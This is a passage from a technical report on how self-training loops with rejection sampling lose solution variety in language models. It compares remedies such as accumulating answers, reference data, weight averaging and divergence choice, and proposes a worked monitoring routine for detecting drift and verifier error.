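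Keeping all accepted answers, and not only the winners, gives much stronger protection against drift. Suppose every round adds M accepted answers to a prompt, nothing leaves the training set, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in the whole set. Round n then replaces only a fraction 1/n of the mixture. By the formula that Riis derived for partly renewed data, the variety left after T rounds is the starting variety multiplied by

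(1 − 1/M) · (1 − 1/(4M)) · (1 − 1/(9M)) · … · (1 − 1/(T²M)).

If each round adds four accepted answers and keeps the old ones, 65 per cent of the variety remains after ten rounds, compared with 6 per cent if each round discards the old answers. With the old answers kept, variety never falls below 64 per cent, however many rounds follow. These figures were calculated for this report, assuming equal rewards and exact learning, and have not been tested on language models.

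The drawback of accumulating answers across rounds depends on the verifier. If the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, the ideal target is the same in every round, and accumulation doesn't change it. With graded rewards, later targets are more selective, so training on old answers pulls the model back toward earlier targets. Mistakes that the verifier once accepted also stay in the training set until someone rechecks them.

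### Mixing in reference data

A developer can also add data from the reference model, or from people, to every round. Ferbach and colleagues analyse this version of their loop, in which a user picks one of K outputs. Now reference data make up a share 1/(1 + λ) of each training set and picks the rest, where λ is the ratio of picks to reference data. If the loop starts at the reference distribution, Ferbach and colleagues prove that in every later round

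E[exp(r)] ≥ E_ref[exp(r)] + λ/(1 + λ)³ · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[exp(r)] / exp(r*),

where the subscript "ref" marks averages over the reference distribution and r* is again the highest reward. The model therefore stays better than the reference model, as long as rewards vary. They also prove that if λ < 1/(K − 1),

KL(model from reference) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The second result follows from the earlier fact that one round of picking multiplies the probability of any output by at most K. If every output is at most m times as likely as in the reference distribution, then after the next round it is at most (1 + λKm)/(1 + λ) times as likely. Repeating this calculation gives a bound of 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), whose logarithm bounds the divergence.

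The condition on λ is strict, and a mixture that meets it hardly improves the model. Picks must make up less than 1/K of the training data, or under a quarter when users choose from four outputs. In the earlier example, half of the reference model's answers have reward 1 and the rest 0. With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, the divergence can never exceed 0.92 nats, but the share of good answers in an ideal loop levels off at 53.5 per cent. With equal amounts of reference data and picks, for which the theorem gives no bound, it levels off at about 65 per cent. Without reference data, it would approach 100 per cent (all figures calculated here).

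In practice, the loop may remain stable with λ above the theorem's limit. In Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, selecting images by classifier confidence had made the classes increasingly unequal. When they repeated it with λ = 1/2, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They kept one image in 20. If that corresponds to K = 20, the theorem requires λ below 1/19, so the loop was stable well outside the range that the proof covers.

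If training is exact, mixing also ensures that every answer, including wrong ones, keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability, regardless of the selection. Passing the reference answers through the verifier first avoids protecting the wrong ones, and with a right-or-wrong verifier it makes the target the same as the ideal loop's. The developer can sample and check the reference answers once and reuse them in every round, though repeating the same texts carries the risk of fragility described earlier.

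### Going back towards an earlier model

A developer can store an early model instead of answers, and average its parameters with those of a later one. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) kept rising, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They then averaged the parameters of a late checkpoint equally with those of the checkpoint after the first pass. On GSM8K, the averaged model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint. On MATH problems, it did 5 to 7 per cent better when a reward model or a majority vote chose among many answers.

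Dang and colleagues explain the difference from temperature by a bound. If ρ is a model's pass rate on a random test problem, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + Var(ρ)]^(k/2).

A model does badly even when given many attempts at each problem if its average error is high or its pass rate varies greatly between problems. For example, of two models that are right half the time overall, one with a 50 per cent pass rate on every problem has a pass@4 of 94 per cent, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@4 of 50 per cent (calculated here). Raising the temperature reduced the variance but increased the average error. Averaging the weights reduced both.

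There is no theory of which distribution an averaged network represents, so this remedy fails the first test. It passes the second whenever the averaged model keeps the early checkpoint's ability, which the results suggest it often does. But Dang and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed data rather than in a rejection-sampling loop, so averaging a late round's model with an early one still needs testing.

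Ordinary reinforcement learning is no substitute for a rejuvenation move. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simple problem with several equally good actions and one bad action. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, end up choosing a single good action with probability 1, provided that the updates are small enough. The cause resembles the selection bias that Gai and colleagues describe, except that chance decides which action gets ahead. With a penalty on divergence from the starting model, the good actions keep their starting proportions if REINFORCE converges, so the penalty can preserve variety but not add it. At least in this idealised setting, a model that lost solutions during a loop would therefore not regain them from a later stage of reinforcement learning.

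Rollback, the crudest way of going back, returns the model to an earlier checkpoint when an indicator such as token entropy drops too far. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that entropy is a poor trigger by itself. Rollback recovers whatever the checkpoint could do, but it also discards useful training, and the loop will probably lose variety again if nothing else changes.

No study discussed here tests entropy-triggered rollback in a loop, but one experiment by Dang and colleagues comes close. They started reinforcement learning from three models: the last fine-tuned checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint with the best pass@4, and the averaged model. The earlier checkpoint improved more readily than the last one, and the averaged model did best. This suggests that averaging is better than a full rollback where both are possible.

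### Changing the training divergence

The remaining remedy changes what training minimises. The target is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Forward KL, the divergence of the target from the model being trained, is more sensitive to lost solutions, while reverse KL mainly penalises wrong answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to reverse KL.

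They also show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises forward KL when the samples come from the reference model. A loop therefore starts by minimising the divergence that favours variety. Its outputs can still become less varied through drift, and from the second round on it trains towards a newer model's correct answers rather than the reference model's.

α-DPG keeps the original target. It samples from the current model and scores each correct answer by the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. If the target gives two solutions a probability of 0.2 each, and the current model gives them 0.01 and 0.96, their ratios are 20 and 0.21. A parameter α moves the method from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. To limit noise, it caps the scores, which slows the recovery of very rare solutions. Solutions that never appear in a sample get no boost.

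Kruszewski and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean and tested it on 200 problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |

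The trade-off is clear, but the gain in pass@256 at α = 0.25 is four problems out of 200, too few to show that the model learned to solve more than before. At α = 0.9, the trained model kept nearly all of the starting model's coverage and most of GRPO's gain in accuracy. The bonus for unlikely proofs did equally well, so changing the divergence is not the only way to get this result.

A loop could borrow the idea by weighting each accepted answer by its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. This would hold the target fixed, but the weights become very uneven after a few rounds, so the developer would have to watch their effective sample size (ESS). This combination is a proposal of this report and has not been tested.

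*The Choice of Divergence* proposes a simpler method, DPH-RL. Before training, the developer samples eight answers to every problem from the reference model. Problems that the reference model solves nearly every time go into a rehearsal set, where training only keeps the new model close to the stored answers. On the other problems, the new model is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In its forward-KL form, rehearsal amounts to fine-tuning on stored correct answers, so it would be easy to add to a filtering loop.

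The paper tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries. On the benchmark it trained for, GRPO raised accuracy from 42.4 to 58.5 per cent but lowered pass@16 from 75.0 to 67.7 per cent. A version of DPH-RL that rehearsed only problems the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts reached 61.4 per cent accuracy and 73.5 per cent pass@16. It limited the loss in pass@16 by rehearsing just 8 per cent of the problems, though pass@16 still ended slightly below where it began.

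### The case for leaving the loop alone

Narrowing may be what the developer wants. People who ask an assistant a question read one answer, so a better pass@256 doesn't help them. In the Lean experiment, the model with the best coverage was 8 percentage points less accurate than GRPO on a single attempt. In *The Choice of Divergence*, a version that rehearsed every problem in the training set had the highest pass@16 of all the trained models, at 76.6 per cent, but its accuracy of 57.4 per cent was below that of plain GRPO.

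The objection is stronger when the loop is meant to make a model safer. Some of the modes that training removed were harmful, and most remedies do not distinguish these from the useful ones. If a reference model gives harmful answers to some prompt 10 per cent of the time, and unfiltered reference data make up half of every training set, an exact learner will give them at least 5 per cent of the time for as long as the loop runs (calculated here). Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves variety but makes the model adhere less strictly to the verifier. They see little risk in theorem proving, but note that looser adherence could be more worrying when developers align a model with particular policies or behaviours.

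Variety also gives a faulty verifier more chances to make mistakes. Sampling at a higher temperature or more broadly produces more unusual answers, and a reward model may overrate some of them because its training data contained nothing similar. A developer who raises the temperature to recover a few lost solutions may therefore train on answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. This is much less likely with a proof checker such as Lean.

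These objections apply most strongly to the last round. Earlier rounds have to leave the next one varied outputs to select from. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning progressed slowly from the most narrowed checkpoint, which suggests that losing variety early slows later training. A developer could therefore protect variety in the early rounds and let the outputs narrow in the final one. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a similar schedule, raising α gradually during training, but have not yet tried it.

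## A monitoring routine worked through with numbers

No single measure separates all the causes of narrowing, so a developer needs several, recorded the same way every round. The routine below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. The closest existing example is the strategy count by Yu and colleagues, who sampled answers to a fixed set of 200 prompts from the starting model and again at four points in training, though they studied reinforcement learning rather than a filtering loop.

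### Before the first round

1. Choose about 300 prompts, half from the training set and half held out of it.
2. Sample the reference model's answers to all of them and label the solution strategies among the correct ones.
3. Save a few accepted answers for each strategy and keep them out of training.
4. Write down the sampling settings, the version of the verifier and the size of change that will count as an alarm.

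The training half is meant to detect drift, which occurs on prompts whose answers the model learns from. The held-out half shows whether narrowing spreads to other problems. Samples drawn for monitoring from either half should stay out of the training set.

A prompt with only one workable solution cannot be used to detect whether a model has lost strategies. To find problems with several solutions, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked a language model for four approaches to each MATH training problem that was neither too easy nor too hard. They discarded the approaches that a smaller model could not carry out, then kept the problems that still had at least three distinct approaches. About a third of the 7,500 problems passed, and the process cost roughly 110 dollars.

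Lee and colleagues also used a language model to group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched human labels on 85 per cent of 80 test pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80 per cent. For monitoring, the judge should match new answers to the list of strategies from round 0, because if it forms new groups each round, they may not correspond across rounds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests a quick check on such a list. It repeated its whole procedure twice on 20 problems to see whether new strategies kept turning up.

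The first sample should be larger than the later ones. A strategy that makes up 2 per cent of the reference model's answers is missing from 27 per cent of batches of 64 answers, but from fewer than 1 per cent of batches of 256 (calculated here). Drawing 256 answers to each prompt takes 76,800 generations, but this is done only once.

### What to log and what it costs

| Logged item | Source | Extra cost per round |
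|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers per prompt | The loop's own training data | None |
| Effective sample size (ESS) across prompts | The same counts, weighted as in the training loss | None |
| Pass@1 and pass@k | 64 new answers to each of the 300 prompts | 19,200 generations |
| Surviving strategies and their effective number | Labels for the correct answers among these | About 14 dollars |
| Likelihood of the saved answers | Up to eight saved answers per prompt | Up to 2,400 forward passes |

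The labelling cost is extrapolated from Lee and colleagues, who paid about 7 dollars to group up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. In a large loop, the routine adds relatively few generations. Zeng and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 11,500 problems, or 736,000 generations per round, so the routine's 19,200 would have added 2.6 per cent (calculated here). Their own checks, with 32 answers to each of 600 problems, also take 19,200 generations per temperature, and they describe the added computation as negligible.

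On a small budget, pass@k for large k should be dropped first, because it is the main reason for drawing 64 answers per prompt. Drawing 16 instead would reduce the total to 4,800 generations, though the frequencies of rare strategies would then be too noisy to track individually. Strategies could next be labeled only every second round, or only when the likelihood of the saved answers changes. If the sampled text is stored, a skipped round can be labeled later. The accepted counts and the likelihood check on the saved answers should stay, since the counts take no extra work and the check needs no new samples.

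Simpler measures of variety are poor substitutes for the labels. Lee and colleagues found that word overlap, embeddings and counts of distinct equations usually distinguished solution sets with one approach from those with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three. These measures may therefore miss the early part of a decline.

The judge that labels strategies should not also be used to compute the reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety as measured by one judge, the number of approaches that judge counted fell by 18 per cent during training. The number counted by a second judge, which was not used in training, fell by 38 per cent.

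### One prompt over six rounds

Suppose a prompt in the training set has six correct strategies. The reference model uses them with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and it is wrong the remaining 30 per cent of the time. An ideal loop removes the wrong answers and divides each of the six probabilities by 0.7. The sum of the squared shares is then 0.293, so the effective number of strategies is 1/0.293, or about 3.4. (The version based on entropy, which Yu and colleagues use, would give 4.2. The version with squares is more convenient here because drift has a simple effect on it.)

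Suppose that each round keeps eight accepted answers and the next model copies their frequencies exactly. Variety, the probability that two random answers use different strategies, starts at 0.707. It falls by an average of one eighth per round, by the drift formula given earlier. After six rounds, an average of 45 per cent (0.875⁶) is left. Variety is then 0.317, or about 1.5 effective strategies (1/(1 − 0.317)).

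The following chances of survival are exact for this model of drift and, like the other figures in the example, calculated here.

| Strategy | Reference model | Ideal loop | Chance of surviving six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 43% | 72% |
| B | 20% | 29% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 14% | 31% |
| D | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| E | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| F | 2% | 3% | 7% |

On average, 1.9 of the six strategies survive. In about a quarter of runs only one survives, and it is not always the strategy that was most common at the start. The next table shows the developer's log for this prompt.

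| Logged item | Reference model | Ideal loop | Loop that copies eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers out of 64 | 45 | 64 | 64 |
| Pass@1 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass@16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Surviving strategies | 6 | 6 | 1.9 on average |
| Effective number of strategies | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Log-likelihood of saved answers | Baseline | 0.36 nats higher for every strategy | Much lower for lost strategies |

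The first three items are the same for the ideal loop and the degenerating one. ESS across prompts doesn't distinguish them either, because the prompt supplies eight accepted answers in every round. The developer can detect the loss of strategies only from the strategy labels and the saved answers, and must look at the saved answers separately for each strategy, because those that use a surviving strategy become more likely.

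Real models show a milder version of this pattern. When Lee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3 to 64.4 per cent, but the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Lee and colleagues do not separate drift from other causes.

### From pattern to cause

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Confirming test | Response |
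|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 rises and correct strategies keep their relative shares | Wanted concentration | Compare strategies at equal numbers of correct answers | Leave the loop alone |
| ESS across prompts is far below the number of solved prompts | A few prompts dominate | Repeat one round with equal weight for every prompt | Cap accepted answers per prompt, or sample hard prompts more |
| Different strategies disappear on different prompts and in different runs | Drift | Repeat with new seeds, then with twice as many accepted answers | Keep more answers per prompt, including old ones |
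| The same kinds of strategy disappear in every run | Training, sampling settings or a hidden preference in the verifier | Train on unfiltered samples; compare the acceptance rates of the strategies | Adjust the temperature, the training method or the verifier |
| More answers pass, but fewer of those that pass are correct | Verifier error | Check a random sample of accepted answers by hand | Repair the verifier and recheck stored answers |
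| Prompts with accepted answers in round 0 now have none | Lost prompts | Draw more answers, with different sampling settings | Train on saved answers, or average with an earlier model |

A developer should rule out software faults before using the table, because they can produce the same symptoms as several of its rows. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) report one such fault in how people use vLLM, a popular program for generating text. If a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every prompt in the batch receives the same random draws. If the next round uses the same seed, the draws repeat, and training reinforces whatever phrases they happened to produce.

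In one experiment, a small model trained for three rounds on its own filtered text. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when the same seed was used for every prompt, but stayed above 0.99 when each prompt had its own seed. Seed reuse is easy to recognise because answers to unrelated prompts begin with the same words. It caused no such loss at a temperature of 0.7, so loops that sample at higher temperatures are more at risk.

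Formatting can also fail. In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 training steps. The model had started to write until it reached the length limit, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 95 to 1 per cent. In a log of accepted answers, this would look like the loss of nearly every prompt. Recording answer length and the share of correctly formatted answers takes almost no effort and would reveal the problem at once.

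A model may still be able to solve a prompt when none of its sampled answers were accepted. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling produced at least one correct answer to 23.8 per cent of a set of hard problems. Adding random embeddings to the input raised this to 49.7 per cent with the same model and number of samples. A developer should therefore try other sampling settings before concluding that training has destroyed an ability.

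Verifier error is hard to see in the log because most of the entries depend on the verifier's own verdicts. It can occur even when final answers are checked against an answer key. In the first round of a loop on GSM8K, *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) applied further checks to solutions with correct final answers, and about 34 per cent failed at least one. The checks may have misjudged some sound solutions. Still, after five rounds the loop that used all the checks reached 51.2 per cent on MATH problems, against 46.2 per cent for the loop that checked only final answers.

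If the audit does find bad answers in the training set, repairing the verifier is probably a better use of effort than drawing more samples. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared two tests of whether a program ran, one stricter than the other, in a loop for writing programs. The loop with the stricter test did better with a quarter of the generation and checking.

The response to a systematic loss of strategies depends on its cause. If the cause is the model's own bias toward certain strategies, *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes an alternative to changing the temperature. The model generates several approaches, and each serves as a hidden instruction for a new solution. Rare strategies then enter the training set more often than they would through the model's ordinary sampling. Because this deliberately changes the strategies' relative shares,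 the ideal loop is no longer the right baseline.

### Repeating the loop with new seeds

Rerunning the loop with new random seeds is the most direct test for drift. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows drift in a toy problem with three equally likely correct answers. Under GRPO, each of the five runs collapsed to a single answer. Three runs collapsed to the first answer, and one run collapsed to each of the other two.

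The result is harder to interpret when the strategies start with unequal shares, because drift then favours the more common ones. Under drift alone, a strategy's chance of being the last survivor equals its starting share, so strategy A in the worked example would win 43 per cent of the time. If it won all five runs, drift would be an unlikely explanation, because drift alone would produce that result only 1.4 per cent of the time (calculated here).

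Theory does not settle which outcome to expect. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models STaR as a process in which the same solution comes to dominate despite noise, and GRPO as drift among correct solutions. But *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives a winner-takes-all result for the average update of a GRPO variant, without noise. Both papers use simplified models, and neither model describes fine-tuning on all accepted answers.

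A developer who can do only one run can compare prompts instead. Drift does not change average shares over many prompts, so the developer can identify each prompt's most common strategy in round 0 and track its share of correct answers, averaged over prompts. If that average rises steadily, something is favouring common strategies. The starting share must come from a second sample of the reference model, because a strategy may have been the most common in the first sample partly by luck. This test is derived here and has not been tested on language models.

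A further test is to double the number of accepted answers. With 16 accepted answers instead of eight, the worked example keeps 68 per cent of its variety after six rounds instead of 45 per cent (calculated here). Accepting more answers would not reduce verifier errors in the same way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise distinguishes reward noise in GRPO from finite-sampling noise, which decreases as the number of answers per prompt grows.

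### Training on unfiltered samples

Another control shows what the filter contributes. The developer runs a second copy of the model through the same rounds, with the same prompts and the same number of training answers, but picks those answers at random. If both copies narrow equally, the filter is not the cause, but if only the filtered copy narrows, the verifier is worth checking.

Matching the amount of data is essential. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares self-training with learning from a stronger model, which in their usual forms kept 50 and 247 examples per round, respectively. It therefore gave every version the same number of examples from the same source, and repeated each with three seeds. It also tested a frozen model to show how much the scores change by chance.

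The unfiltered copy's accuracy can also change with training, so a developer has to run this control rather than assume its result. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), one round of training on unchecked answers raised a 30-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on a programming benchmark from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training*, the unfiltered version rose from 45.5 to 46.8 per cent on MATH problems after one round, then fell to 41.4 per cent by the fifth.

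The control also drifts somewhat faster than the filtered loop, because on average only 5.6 of its eight unfiltered answers to the worked prompt are correct. Its expected variety among the correct strategies falls by 19 per cent in the first round, compared with 12.5 per cent in the filtered loop (calculated here). A slightly larger loss of variety in the control is therefore not evidence that the filter protects variety.

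Each control repeats the loop, so it takes far more compute than the monitoring. Two rounds on part of the training set may be enough, since drift begins with the first round. But a short control would miss a decline that starts late, as in the unfiltered version just described.

### Noise and false alarms

Some of the measures are noisy for a single prompt but steady on average. With 45 labelled correct answers to the worked prompt, an effective number of 3.4 could easily come out anywhere between 3.0 and 4.0. The simple calculation from observed shares is also too low in small samples, at about 3.2 for 45 answers and 2.6 for eight. Counting pairs removes most of this error. If cⱼ of c correct answers use strategy j, the sum of

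cⱼ(cⱼ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

over all strategies estimates the probability that two answers share a strategy, and one over the result is the effective number. In the example, this probability rises on average from 0.29 to 0.38 in the first round. With 300 similar prompts, the sampling error of the average would be about 0.002, so the routine could detect drift almost immediately. These figures are calculated here and assume correct labels and independent prompts.

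Counts of surviving strategies produce more false alarms. If a developer samples the unchanged reference model twice, with 64 answers each time, an average of 0.36 of the six strategies will appear in the first batch but not the second. Over 300 such prompts, that is more than 100 apparent losses (also calculated here). The developer should measure this rate directly and subtract it.

Differences between training runs can be much larger than sampling error. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one fixed model varied by about three percentage points depending on which prompts the software processed together. On hard problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs with different training and data seeds differed by 4 to 8 points. A five-point fall in pass@1 in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Small test sets add to the problem,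 and Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Frequent checking further raises the risk of a false alarm. A log with seven measures over six rounds contains 42 comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 88 per cent. Requiring the same measure to cross its limit in two successive rounds lowers that chance to at most 9 per cent (both calculated here). The gain is smaller if the reference sample was unusual, because every later comparison then has the same error. This is another reason to make that sample large.

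No study discussed here has validated a threshold for any of these measures across language models. The N/2 limit for resampling and Verma's alarm level for searches are only rules of thumb. Yu and colleagues describe partial collapse only relative to a "predeclared retention threshold" and do not propose a value. Even their best-preserved model lost some of its effective strategies, so a rule that treats any decline as collapse would flag every run.

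Until someone does this work, developers have to set limits from their own data. They can compare two samples from the reference model to see how much each measure varies without training, and repeat the run with different seeds to see how much it varies between runs. A value outside both ranges for two rounds is a reasonable trigger for investigation. Developers should then save the current model and run the confirming test before changing the loop. Changing the loop should require stronger evidence than investigating, because investigating a false alarm takes some computing time, whereas an unnecessary remedy can undo useful training.
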